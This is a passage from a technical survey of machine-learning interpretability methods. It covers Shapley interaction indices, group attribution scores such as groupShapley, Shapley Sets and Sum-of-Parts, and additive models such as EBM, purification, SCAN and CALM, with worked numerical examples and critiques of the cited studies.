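Faith-Shap comes close to the rule that applies to every team of two or more. Shapley-Taylor gives the pairs the wrong sign, as if people contributed only by cooperating well. Its scores for single people describe them working alone, and efficiency then requires the pair scores to make up the whole total.

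Shapley-Taylor also does better on a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least two of three inputs are present and 0 otherwise. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each individual input 0. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values give each individual input 1/3 and each pair 0, so the model appears to have no interactions even though it depends entirely on combinations of inputs.

Despite these differences, all three efficient indices give the same score for each individual input if we split each group's score equally among its members. This rule satisfies all four Shapley axioms, so the result must be the Shapley value.

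An interaction score can be ambiguous even when its sign is right. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that a negative score can mean that two inputs substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. At (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, x1 OR x2 and x1(1 − x2) both have an interaction of −1. The main effects are 1 and 1 for substitution and 1 and 0 for switching, so they distinguish the two cases here. But with more inputs and a low order limit, the scores for single inputs may also contain parts of larger interactions.

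There is little evidence on how readers interpret displays of interactions. In the user study *EUCA* (2021), only a few participants correctly interpreted a heatmap of two interacting features. The paper *shapiq* (2024), which describes a software package that computes these indices, warns that plots of higher-order interactions can overload users and lead them to misread a model.

### When the indices agree

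Each of the three efficient indices gives a group its own dividend plus some mixture of the dividends of groups larger than the order limit. If those larger groups all have zero dividends, all three indices give each group just its own dividend.

Bordt and von Luxburg use this to connect Shapley values with additive models. If a model is a sum of functions of at most n inputs each, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order n all recover its components exactly, as long as the game is suitable. For a model with no interactions, ordinary Shapley values are enough. They trained such a model on US census data to predict long commutes, and the KernelSHAP scores for one feature almost exactly matched the model's curve for that feature.

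Every removal rule meets the first condition on the game, which is that v(T) depends only on the inputs in T and that v equals the model's output when all inputs are present. The n-Shapley values start at the Shapley value when n is 1. This condition is enough for them to reach the game's full decomposition, the complete list of dividends, when n is the total number of inputs.

Recovery at a lower order also requires a removal rule that doesn't create interactions the model doesn't need. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the conditional rule meets this requirement if the inputs are independent. They also prove that interventional SHAP, which sets inputs by intervention and in practice uses the marginal rule, meets it even if the inputs are correlated. A fixed baseline meets it too, because its decomposition is minimal.

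Independence is essential for the conditional rule. For the model x1 + x2, where the inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ, the conditional game has main effects (1 + ρ)x1 and (1 + ρ)x2 and an interaction of −ρ(x1 + x2). The Shapley value of x1 is then (1 + ρ/2)x1 − (ρ/2)x2, which depends on x2 although the model just adds the two inputs. Gevaert and Saeys note that Shapley-Taylor with the conditional rule can also give a nonzero score to inputs the model doesn't use.

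The indices recover the components defined by the chosen removal rule, not the terms in which someone wrote or trained the model, so the analyst still has to choose a removal rule even when the indices agree.

We also don't usually know in advance how high the order must be. Bordt and von Luxburg computed full decompositions for several kinds of model on datasets with at most 10 inputs and found that the amount of interaction between inputs differed greatly among models. Nearest-neighbor classifiers, which predict from the most similar training cases, tended to have very high-order interactions and lower accuracy than additive models, which have no interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that people can still understand such a classifier by looking at the similar cases, so a model with a complicated decomposition isn't always hard to explain.

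High-order interactions are also difficult to estimate. In tests with checkerboard functions, which have a single interaction, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of samples. With too few samples, false interactions appeared at lower orders.

### Interactions in survival and house-price models

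The 2026 paper *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* calculates n-Shapley values separately at each point in time, using the marginal rule and mostly order 2. The interactions depend on whether the survival model predicts a patient's hazard (the risk of the event at a given moment) or the probability of surviving past that moment.

In a standard Cox model, the logarithm of the hazard is a sum of single-input effects, so it has no interactions. The hazard itself is a product of single-input factors, and the paper proves that interactions appear in both the hazard and the survival probability. It recommends including pairs of inputs in explanations of survival models that capture nonlinear effects.

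One application was to a boosted-tree model that uses nine features to predict survival in patients with uveal melanoma, an eye cancer. Among 77 patients, age, tumor diameter and the rate of cell division mattered most. A small tumor and a low rate of cell division each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The paper suggests that the two features are partly redundant in the model.

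The survival scale could also explain that sign. In a Cox model without interactions on the log-hazard scale, two factors that each raise survival always have a negative interaction on the survival scale when all the survival probabilities involved are above about 37%. Repeating the analysis on the log-hazard scale would help distinguish this effect from redundancy in the model. With pairs added, patients with similar values of a feature also had more similar single scores for it.

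A second application was a neural network that combined microscope images with eight clinical features and was trained on data from 990 breast cancer patients. For one patient, at 4.24 years, the explanation showed a strong interaction between having no cancer in the lymph nodes and having had a lumpectomy, a breast-conserving operation. Image regions interacted with each other, as did clinical features, but no image region interacted with a clinical feature. This is one patient at one time, so it doesn't establish that the network generally keeps image and clinical data separate.

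In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) instead apply Integrated Gradients repeatedly. The first pass gives each input a score, and the second splits each of those scores among the inputs again. They explained three house valuations in Taipei this way and found that distance to the metro, the number of nearby shops and latitude appeared to act jointly.

This method's scores add up to the change in output, but they don't recover the components of a model that is a sum of single-input and pairwise terms. For x1x2 at (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the first pass assigns 1/2 to each input. The second pass assigns 1/4 to each input alone and 1/2 to the pair, although the output comes entirely from the interaction. Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values of order 2 all assign 1 to the pair.

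## Scores for whole groups of inputs

Interaction indices measure how inputs work together, but someone explaining a model's output for a long text or an image often wants to know how much a phrase or one part of the picture contributed overall. Group scores give one number for each group. They also keep explanations short, since 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs but can be sorted into five groups.

### Pure interaction and total contribution

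A group's pure interaction is its dividend, the amount it adds beyond what its smaller subgroups add. Its total contribution also includes what those subgroups add, including single members. In the three-player game from the first section, player 2 earns 2 alone, player 3 earns 4 alone, and together they earn 7. Their pure interaction is 7 − 2 − 4 = 1, and their total contribution is 7.

A group's importance and its pure interaction can be very different. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) restates the known result that a group of two or more players has a dividend of zero if one of them adds the same amount, however large, to every coalition it joins. A phrase can therefore contain the most important word in a text and still have no pure interaction.

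The removal rule fixes every dividend. To compute a group's total score, we also have to decide how to divide the dividends of interactions that involve both members of the group and outsiders. For example, in the model x1x2x3 with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values of inputs 1 and 2 add up to 2/3. If we instead treat {1,2} as one player, there are only two players, and the output is zero unless both are present, so each gets 1/2.

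The difference matters for text. If inputs 1 and 2 are the tokens "rain" and "-ing" and input 3 is another word, the score of "raining" depends on whether we count tokens or words.

### Where the conflict comes from

When an interaction involves *a* members of the group and *b* outsiders, the members' Shapley values together include *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its dividend. If the group is treated as a single player, it gets 1/(1 + *b*). These shares are equal when *b* = 0 or *a* = 1, so the two totals can differ only because of interactions with at least two members and at least one outsider.

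Efficiency doesn't determine which total is right. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a large family of efficient rules, the Harsanyi set, that divide each dividend among the inputs involved using any nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The Shapley value uses equal weights, while treating {1,2} as one player gives those two inputs a combined weight of one half.

The Banzhaf value avoids the conflict when two inputs merge, as an earlier section showed, but not when three do. In this example, the Banzhaf values of the three inputs add up to 3/4, while a single player made up of all three has a value of 1.

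Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, argue that we should accept the conflict, and they propose a new group score. It counts only interactions that include every member of the group, and takes the group's proportional share of each:

φ(S) = Σ_{T ⊇ S} |S|/|T| · m(T)

Here m(T) is the effect of the interaction T. Zheng and colleagues use both AND and OR interactions, but ordinary dividends are enough to compare the scores. For the group {1,2}, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zeros, they are:

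| Model | Dividend | Sum of Shapley values | Score as one player | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x1x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1x3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x1x2x3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The new score is neither a pure interaction nor a total. It is not a total because the group {x1, x2} scores 0 for the model x1 + x2, even though these two inputs produce the whole output.

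Zheng and colleagues attribute the conflict to interactions that include some but not all of the group's members. This correctly describes the gap between their score and the sum of the Shapley values. But it doesn't explain why merging the members changes the total from 2/3 to 1/2 in x1x2x3, where the only interaction includes both members. In x1x3, where the interaction includes just one member, summing and merging give the same total.

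The score is more useful for checking whether a group is a natural unit for the model. Zheng and colleagues add up the absolute strengths of the interactions that include the whole group, and divide by the same sum over all interactions that include any member. In both sums, they weight each interaction by the group's share of it. In networks trained on artificial functions, this ratio averaged 0.95 for groups that always act together, 0.59 for groups that sometimes do and 0.01 for groups that never do.

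They also tested it on movie reviews with the language model BERT-large. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a ratio of 0.74, and "Rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, had a ratio of 0.43. The first ratio is higher, as we would expect, but 0.43 is far from 0, and there is no obvious cutoff below which a group stops being a unit.

### Groups as players: groupShapley

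Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, sort all the inputs into groups and calculate a Shapley value for each group. These values satisfy the Shapley axioms with the groups as players. Each value is a sum over 2^(G−1) combinations for G groups, compared with 2^(M−1) for M single inputs. Going from 50 inputs to five groups therefore reduces the number of combinations in each sum by a factor of more than 10^13.

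Their main theorem gives two conditions under which a group's score equals the sum of its members' Shapley values:

1. The model is a sum of functions that each depend on one group.
2. The groups are independent of each other.

The score is then the average output of the group's own function given its inputs, minus that function's overall average. The theorem includes the second condition because groupShapley uses the conditional rule, which can create interactions between correlated inputs even if the model has none. With a fixed baseline or the marginal rule, the first condition is enough.

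The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When all inputs are in groups, groupShapley divides each dividend equally among the groups involved. The two totals therefore agree on any interaction with the same number of inputs from each of its groups, such as a product of one input from each of two groups.

This argument helps to interpret the simulations by Jullum and colleagues, who used ten normally distributed inputs in three or five groups. As the argument predicts, the totals stayed equal when they added products of two inputs from different groups to a linear model. With more complicated pairwise terms, they reported a large difference even for independent inputs. But those terms also take one input from each of two groups, so the exact totals are equal. The reported difference is probably sampling error, since they estimated each conditional average from 1,000 random draws.

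Grouping can solve the problem of copied columns. In the running example, adding an exact copy of x2 lowered the conditional Shapley value of x1. If we group x2 with its copy, x1 gets its original score of 0.367 again and the group gets 0.233, the original score of x2. Without grouping, the scores of x2 and its copy add up to 0.244. The red, blue and white columns can likewise form one group, which gives a single score for the car's color.

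Choosing the groups is harder. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping inputs by meaning or by correlation, and say there is "no gold standard". In a car insurance example, they sorted 23 inputs into personal information, track record and car information. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in five years, personal information lowered the predicted probability of a claim, while the track record raised it and the car raised it by less. These scores are easy to read, but they don't show whether age, income or occupation lowered the prediction.

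### Shapley Sets: groups the model cannot separate

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, let the model determine the groups. Two sets of inputs A and B interact if

v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) ≠ 0

The algorithm, adapted from an optimization method, puts interacting inputs in the same group:

1. Start a group with one input and test it against all the remaining inputs together.
2. If they interact, split the remaining inputs in half and test each half. Continue down to single inputs, and add those that interact to the group.
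3. Test the enlarged group against the rest, because its new members may interact with further inputs. Repeat until the group stops growing.
4. Start the next group with an input that has no group yet.

The number of tests grows in proportion to n log n for n inputs. Each group then gets one score, v(group) − v(∅).

For the model x1 + 2x2x3 at (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the test of x1 against the other two inputs gives 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0, so x1 forms its own group. The test of x2 against x3 gives 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so they belong together. The group scores are 1 for x1 and 2 for {x2, x3}. Each input has a Shapley value of 1, even though removing x2 lowers the output twice as much as removing x1.

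With this grouping, no interaction involves more than one group, so a group also gets the same total whether we sum its inputs' Shapley values, treat it as one player or evaluate it on its own.

With a fixed baseline and perfect tests, the function alone determines the groups. We link two inputs if every way of writing the function requires an interaction that includes both. The groups are then the sets of inputs connected by chains of links. Changing the baseline changes the scores but not the links.

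With the conditional rule, the grouping also depends on the population. If the model is x1 + x3 and x2 is a copy of x3, the algorithm groups x2 with x3 even though the model never uses x2. Sivill and Flach consider this an advantage, because adding an unused copy then leaves the score of x1 unchanged.

In practice the tests can miss interactions, because the algorithm samples random points and treats small differences as zero. Interactions can also cancel at the sampled points. For x1x2 − x1x3 at (1,1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the test of x1 against {x2, x3} gives 0 and misses both interactions. A different pair of points would reveal them. Sivill and Flach also found that under the conditional rule, the groups varied widely depending on the cutoff below which a difference counts as zero.

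On three artificial functions of seven inputs, Shapley Sets had an average error of 0, compared with 0.34, 1.14 and 0.54 for Shapley values. But the experiment defined each input's correct score as its whole group's total, so a Shapley value that gave the input a fair share of that total counted as wrong. In a model of Boston house prices, removing the highest-scoring group from Shapley Sets left the prediction 0.007 to 0.020 from its reference value, while removing KernelSHAP's highest-scoring input left it 0.046 away. This comparison is also uneven, as Sivill and Flach acknowledge, because a group can contain several inputs.

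The main limitation is that groups can become too large to explain anything. For x1x2x3, the method returns one group with the entire output as its score. The same happens for x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4, even though it has only pairwise interactions, because they link all four inputs in a chain. In a large neural network, such chains probably connect almost all the inputs.

### Sum-of-Parts: groups learned during training

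Overlapping groups can avoid this problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) converts a trained model into one whose output is a weighted sum of predictions, each based on one group of inputs. The groups can overlap and can differ from one example to the next.

You and colleagues justify the use of groups with two theorems about how well scores predict masked outputs. For each set T of inputs, they compare the true function's change in output when only T is present with the sum of the scores of all groups inside T. They add up the absolute differences over all possible sets. For x1x2 at (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, single-input scores s1 and s2 have a total error of

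|s1| + |s2| + |1 − s1 − s2|

which is at least 1 whatever the scores are. A score of 1 for the group {1,2} brings the error to zero.

The first theorem gives a lower bound for a larger case, in which d binary inputs are divided into three blocks of equal size. The function is the sum of two products, one of all inputs in the first and second blocks and one of all inputs in the second and third. Finding the best single-input scores is a linear program, and its dual provides the bound. You et al. calculated the bound for increasing d and found that it grows exponentially.

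The total error grows exponentially, but the number of sets grows faster. If we set every score to zero, the total error is 2 · 2^(d/3). For 30 inputs that is 2,048, spread over about a billion sets, so the average error is about 0.000002. The bound also doesn't limit accuracy on complete inputs. The weights in these models can depend on the whole input, so even a model with single-input scores can match the true output exactly when nothing is masked. In the theorem, single-input scores fail because of interactions between inputs. You et al. describe it as a result about correlated inputs, but it involves no data distribution.

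By the second theorem, m groups are enough for zero error on a polynomial with m terms. Each term gets its own group, with the term's value as the score. With a baseline of zeros, these scores are the dividends. Since only the dividends reproduce every masked output, the groups with nonzero scores are unique.

The trained system doesn't look for these groups, however. It works in three steps:

1. An attention module selects 20% of the input for each group, such as 20% of the patches in an image.
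2. The original model, which stays frozen, makes a prediction from each group alone.
3. A second attention module gives each group a weight, often zero, and the system adds up the weighted predictions.

Each prediction includes the individual effects of the group's members, so it measures their total effect rather than only their interaction. A patch that belongs to several groups can be counted several times.

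The learned groups are not unique either. If the original model makes the same prediction from two groups, we can move weight from one to the other without changing the output. Training rewards only correct final answers, so it doesn't favor either group. Fixing the group size at 20% is also a choice that doesn't come from the model.

You and colleagues tested the system on photographs, on reading comprehension and on maps of matter in the universe. They compared it with 14 other methods, some of which apply only to photographs:

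| Task | Original model | Sum-of-Parts | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet-S), error | 9.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC), error | 31.8% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Matter maps (CosmoGrid), squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |

Sum-of-Parts was best or tied for best on every task, but on photographs it made almost three times as many errors as the original model. The comparison favors Sum-of-Parts because it could use up to 20 groups, while most of the other methods were ordinary attribution methods that You and colleagues converted by keeping the top 20% of inputs as a single group. On photographs, Sum-of-Parts had an error 6 percentage points higher with two groups than with five, and its accuracy stopped improving at five.

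The groups matched annotated objects in photographs better than those of any other method, with an overlap score of 0.63 compared with 0.51 for the next best. You et al. also checked whether the shapes of the groups revealed the answer. A network given only which patches were selected did no better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.1%. With the groups from one converted method, accuracy reached 13.4%.

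In the cosmology task, the model predicts the universe's average matter density and how unevenly the matter is spread. Voids, which are regions with little matter, had an average weight of 51% in predictions of density and 42% in predictions of unevenness. Dense clusters had average weights of 34% and 29%, respectively. You et al. present these figures as new findings about cosmological structure. Since the groups aren't unique, it would be worth retraining the model to check whether the percentages stay the same.

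### Group scores from gradients

Gradients can score groups chosen in advance with less computation. *Integrated Directional Gradients* (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) scores the phrases in a sentence's grammatical tree. For each phrase, it measures the slope of the output when all the phrase's inputs change together, and averages this slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. It then drops the sign and scales the results to add up to 1 across all phrases. A phrase's final score is its own scaled result plus those of all the smaller phrases inside it. For "Frenetic but not really funny", which the model classified as negative, "Frenetic but" scored 0.41 and "not really funny" 0.45.

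Sikdar and colleagues call each phrase's own result a dividend. Apart from scaling, it is the sum of the members' Integrated Gradients scores with the sign dropped, so it doesn't measure pure interaction. For x1 + x2 at (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, the two inputs get 0.29 each and the pair gets 0.41, although the model has no interaction. Without the sign, the method also can't show redundancy, where two inputs contribute less together than separately.

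*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to images and also searches for the groups. It starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a segment of the image, then adds pixels whose mixed second derivative with that pixel is large, which indicates an interaction. By default, it builds five sets of up to 2,000 pixels each. It scores each set by adding up directional gradients over random subsets of its pixels. These scores aren't dividends either, because the sum lacks the alternating signs that inclusion–exclusion requires.

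Mehrotra and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels. H-Sets did better than five other methods on all four networks and both image datasets they tested. But the groups depend on where the search begins. For ResNet on ImageNet photographs, the faithfulness score was 0.26 with the default starting pixels and 0.17 with random ones. Plain Integrated Gradients, which doesn't look for interactions, scored 0.23.

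### DIP: interaction and dependence between two groups

Group scores can also describe how well inputs predict a target, such as a house price, instead of how they produce one output. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a group's predictive power as the variance of the target that it explains. Two groups together can explain more or less than the sum of what they explain separately, for two reasons. Interactions between the groups add predictive power that neither has alone, and dependence between them usually makes them partly redundant.

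The difference alone doesn't show which of these causes are present. König and colleagues compare two cases with normally distributed inputs. In the first, the target is x1 + x2 and the inputs are independent. In the second, the target is x1 + x2 + √6 · x1x2 and the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each input alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. The second case has both an interaction and dependence, but their effects on the difference cancel exactly.

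Their method, DIP, finds the best approximation of the target by a function of the first group plus a function of the second. What the full prediction adds to this approximation is the pure interaction h, which averages to zero given either group alone. The theorem then states that

power of both = power of group 1 + power of group 2 + Var(h) − dependence

The dependence term has two parts. The first measures how well each group predicts the other's effect, and the second is twice the covariance of the two effects.

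In the running example, x1 alone explains 67% of the variance of x1x2 and x2 alone explains 44%. These add up to 111%, so the interaction's score in an earlier section was −11%. DIP splits this score into +20% for the interaction and −31% for dependence, which shows that it was negative only because the symptoms are correlated.

Dependence between inputs can also make their joint predictive power greater than the sum of their separate powers. In an example from König and colleagues, homework adds four points to an exam result and a review session adds two, but students who do their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because students who attend and students who don't have the same average result. Attendance becomes informative once we also know who did the homework. The variance explained is 2.25 for homework, 0 for attendance and 3 for both, even though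 the two inputs don't interact.

König and colleagues prove that the split is unique under mild assumptions on the inputs. Even when one input is an exact copy of another, the main parts are unique if a best approximation exists. There is only one best approximation, even if it can be written as a sum in several ways, so it determines the interaction, and the dependence term is the remainder. For example, if the target is x1 and x2 is a copy of x1, the interaction is 0 and the dependence term equals the full variance. Only the division of the dependence term into its two parts is arbitrary.

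This uniqueness holds for two groups chosen in advance and for one population. The interaction part combines all interactions between the groups, so it doesn't show which inputs interact. In return, DIP needs only three additional model fits, however large the groups are.

König and colleagues used DIP to explain a common importance score, the loss in predictive power when we remove one input and retrain the model. In data on 6,496 wines, citric acidity appeared irrelevant by this score. DIP showed that it was one of the best predictors of quality on its own, but that other inputs, mainly volatile acidity, contained much of the same information. In data on California house prices, longitude and latitude had the highest scores, mostly because of interactions, since a location requires both coordinates.

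## Models built as sums or products of readable parts

All the methods so far decompose a model that someone has already trained. An additive model is a decomposition from the start:

g(average output) = β0 + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + … + f_d(xd)

The functions f_1, …, f_d are called shape functions, and each can be a curve of any form. The link function g sets the scale on which the effects add. When the output is a price, g usually leaves it unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, g is usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) trace these models to Hastie and Tibshirani, who in 1986 fitted a smooth curve for each input in turn to whatever the other curves left unexplained. Later versions use small decision trees or one neural network per input.

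A reader needs only one plot per input to read the model. Changing an input from one value to another changes the output, on the link scale, by the difference in height between those two points on its curve, whatever the other inputs are. Only the constants in the formula are arbitrary, since adding 5 to f_1 and subtracting 5 from f_2 leaves the sum unchanged. Centering each curve so that it averages to zero fixes these constants.

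Additive models can't represent interactions, so many versions add terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as f_12(x1, x2), which are shown as heat maps. A common version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds its curves and heat maps from small trees. It fits the main effects first and then adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error.

Adding terms for pairs of inputs makes the decomposition non-unique again, as in the first section, because part of a curve can be moved into a heat map, or back, without changing the model's output. Centering the curves doesn't prevent this, since the part that moves can itself average to zero.

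### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues solve this with purification, which moves everything a main effect could express out of the pairs. In a tree-based model, each pair is a table with one value per cell, and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Average each row, weighting the cells by how common they are. Subtract the average from the row and add it to the main effect of the row's input.
2. Do the same for each column.
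3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Center the main effects and move their averages into the intercept.

If the model has larger groups, the algorithm starts with them and works down to pairs.

In the running example, suppose training has put all of x1x2 into the pair table and left the main effects at zero. The pair table then changes like this:

| | (1,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,0) |
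|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After rows | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| After columns | 0.067 | −0.6 | −0.133 | 0.2 |
| After rows again | 0.133 | −0.533 | −0.2 | 0.133 |
| Limit | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.24 | 0.16 |

Patients with symptom 1 have the values 1 and 0, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1. We move their weighted average, 0.8, to the main effect of x1, which leaves 0.2 and −0.8. The last row is the hierarchically orthogonal interaction that we found by hand for correlated inputs. Any other way of writing x1x2 as two main effects and a pairwise interaction gives the same table.

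The rows need a second pass because subtracting the column averages changes the row averages. With independent inputs it doesn't, so one pass is enough. Lengerich and colleagues state a theorem that, in general, the amount left to move at least halves at every step, but this is false when the inputs are nearly copies of each other. If two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and differ in 1% of cases, every step after the first removes only 2% of what is left. In Lengerich and colleagues' simulations, almost everything moved in the first iteration. InterpretML's implementation, *purify*, lets users stop early at a chosen tolerance and processes rows and columns in random order so that neither input has a systematic advantage.

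Purification can change what people conclude from a model. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the original heat map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive real estate in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, it no longer did. Purification moves less in EBMs because they fit main effects first, but in a model of deaths in intensive care, it still noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure. The purified curve also depended on the distribution used as weights.

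Purification can change how an experiment's results are interpreted. An earlier study tested random forests on simulated genetic data and reached a pessimistic conclusion about how well they learn interactions. The tests included an "interaction only" case, x1x2, and a "synergistic" case, x1 + x2 + x1x2. With equal weights, the purified interaction is the same in both cases, but the main effects are three times as strong in the synergistic one. Lengerich and colleagues therefore interpret the results as showing that forests find equally strong interactions more easily when the inputs also have strong main effects.

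### Constraints during training

Other models are trained under a uniqueness condition. Sun and colleagues (2022) require hierarchical orthogonality in a model called pureGAM, and prove that this makes the best fit unique without reducing its accuracy.

Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, build the zero-mean condition of functional ANOVA into every tree. Their model, ANOVA-BART, is a sum of trees, and each tree is a product with one factor for each input it uses. A factor is 1 if the input is at or below a threshold and a fixed negative number above it. If 60% of cases are at or below the threshold, the negative number is −1.5, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0. Every tree therefore averages to zero over each of its inputs, and so does any sum of trees for the same group.

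ANOVA-BART had better average scores than ordinary Bayesian trees on all seven real datasets in the paper, though some differences were small. Its components were also more stable than those of neural additive models, which use one network per component and lack ANOVA-BART's constraint. An instability score computed from refits on resampled data ranged from 0.08 to 0.52 for ANOVA-BART and from 0.56 to 0.77 for the neural models. The paper attributes this stability to the constraint, but the comparison also replaces neural networks with trees, so it doesn't show which change was responsible.

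### SCAN: finding the groups during training

Most additive models need a list of candidate groups in advance and stop at pairs. SCAN, which Park and colleagues developed in 2026, learns the groups. It adds up many building blocks, each of the form

h(α_1·B_1(x1) + … + α_d·B_d(xd))

where h is an S-shaped function, each B is a smooth step and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. Training pushes most weights in a block toward zero. Afterward, SCAN deletes weights of 0.01 or less, and the inputs that remain in a block form its group.

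SCAN doesn't satisfy a uniqueness condition during training, so a final step applies inclusion–exclusion, averaging over each input independently. This step only has to consider the groups SCAN has found and their subgroups. For x1 + x2 + x1x2, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, it gives

5/4 + (3/2)(x1 − 1/2) + (3/2)(x2 − 1/2) + (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2)

The rewritten form from the first section, with main effect −x1, leads to the same result.

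When inputs are correlated, this step and purification can give different components for the same function, as functional ANOVA and hierarchical orthogonality did in the running example.

Park and colleagues compared SCAN with five other additive models on nine datasets. It was best or tied for best on six. The table compares it with EBM and with XGBoost, a boosted-tree model that has no readable form:

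| Dataset | EBM | SCAN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing, error | 0.473 | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| Wine quality, error | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.635 |
| Microsoft web search, error | 0.759 | 0.744 | 0.712 |
| Yahoo web search, error | 0.775 | 0.763 | 0.731 |
| Madelon, AUC | 0.818 | 0.895 | 0.894 |

On the other four datasets, all classification tasks, SCAN was within 0.002 of XGBoost. Its largest gain was on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 inputs, most of them noise, and many high-order interactions. XGBoost was more accurate on all four regression tasks.

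Park and colleagues tested whether SCAN finds the right components by using three artificial functions whose components are known. They ranked SCAN's components by size and measured how reliably true components ranked above false ones, again as an AUC. SCAN scored between 0.81 and 1.00 for main effects, pairs and triples. The other models, which have no components larger than pairs, scored between 0.42 and 0.95 and lower than SCAN in every comparison.

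SCAN is also fast to train. Going from 10 to 300 inputs raised its training time per pass through the data from 0.25 to 0.45 seconds. For a neural model that fits every pair of inputs, the time rose from 4 seconds to about an hour.

Park and colleagues also applied SCAN to breast cancer, using 12,502 genes to predict whether chemotherapy would eliminate the tumor. After training on 306 patients, SCAN used 53 genes in 61 components: 53 main effects, seven pairs and one triple. Its AUC on 182 patients from another group was 0.726, compared with 0.714 for EBM. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. Since many genes are active together, a different set of 53 might predict about as well.

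### Concurvity

Concurvity means that a function of one input is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the others, h_i(x_i) ≈ Σ h_j(x_j). We can then add any multiple of h_i to the shape function of x_i and subtract the same multiple of h_j from the shape function of each other input x_j, with almost no effect on the predictions. Inputs that are exact copies of each other, discussed in the section on correlated inputs, are the extreme case.

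Under concurvity, many different functions fit the data about equally well, and they differ mainly on combinations of inputs that rarely or never occur. Purification doesn't help choose among them, because it only finds the standard form of one fitted function.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation that has seven inputs. The output is 2·x1² + x5³ + 2·sin(x6) plus noise, and x5 is x3² plus a little noise. Since x5³ is close to x3⁶, a curve for x3 can replace the curve for x5. They trained neural additive models with three sets of inputs:

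| Inputs | Test error |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 |
| x1, x5, x6 | 0.528 |
| x1, x3, x6 | 0.539 |

The errors varied by about 0.01 between training runs, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the model with the right inputs. Someone who saw only the last model would conclude that x3 affects the output directly and x5 not at all.

One proposed remedy adds a penalty during training for correlation between shape functions. If two inputs are identical, the penalized model uses only one of them, but which one is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty on

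min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2

where the inputs have a correlation of 0.9. A stronger penalty made the shape functions less correlated, but they still depended on each other in a nonlinear way.

Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects in this function as −0.1x1 and −0.1x2, which slope downward, but this depends on how they wrote the formula. The minimum of two numbers equals their average minus half the distance between them, so the function can also be written as 0.4x1 + 0.4x2 − |x1 − x2|/2, where the individual effects slope upward. The example therefore combines concurvity with the older problem of moving main effects into interactions.

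They advise showing experts several models that fit about equally well and letting the experts choose using their knowledge of the field. This makes sense if the aim is to learn about the world. They acknowledge that a single model with predictable behavior may be enough for automating a decision.

### CALM: several curves for one input

Even a unique heat map can be hard to read. In a bike-rental model with pairwise terms, the effect of the hour is spread over one curve and seven heat maps. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes conditionally additive local models, or CALMs, which represent a feature's effect as several curves on one plot instead. For bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a single peak around midday. At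 8 am, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off.

Training has three steps:

1. Fit an accurate model such as XGBoost as a reference.
2. For each input that interacts strongly in the reference model, grow a small tree that splits the cases into regions where the input's effect is nearly the same for everyone. An interaction usually suggests a tree for both of its inputs, so the algorithm keeps only trees that bring the sum of curves closer to the reference model.
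3. Fit one curve per region to the original data.

By default, the trees have at most two levels, so an input has at most four curves. These trees can capture some interactions of three inputs, such as a separate hour curve for working days in the second year.

The temperature has different curves before and after 6:30 am, so changing the hour from 6 to 7 also changes the temperature's contribution. CALM marks such points with a dotted line on the hour's plot. Crossing this line adds between 36 and 334 rentals to the change along the hour's own curve, so the reader knows the direction of the jump but not its exact size.

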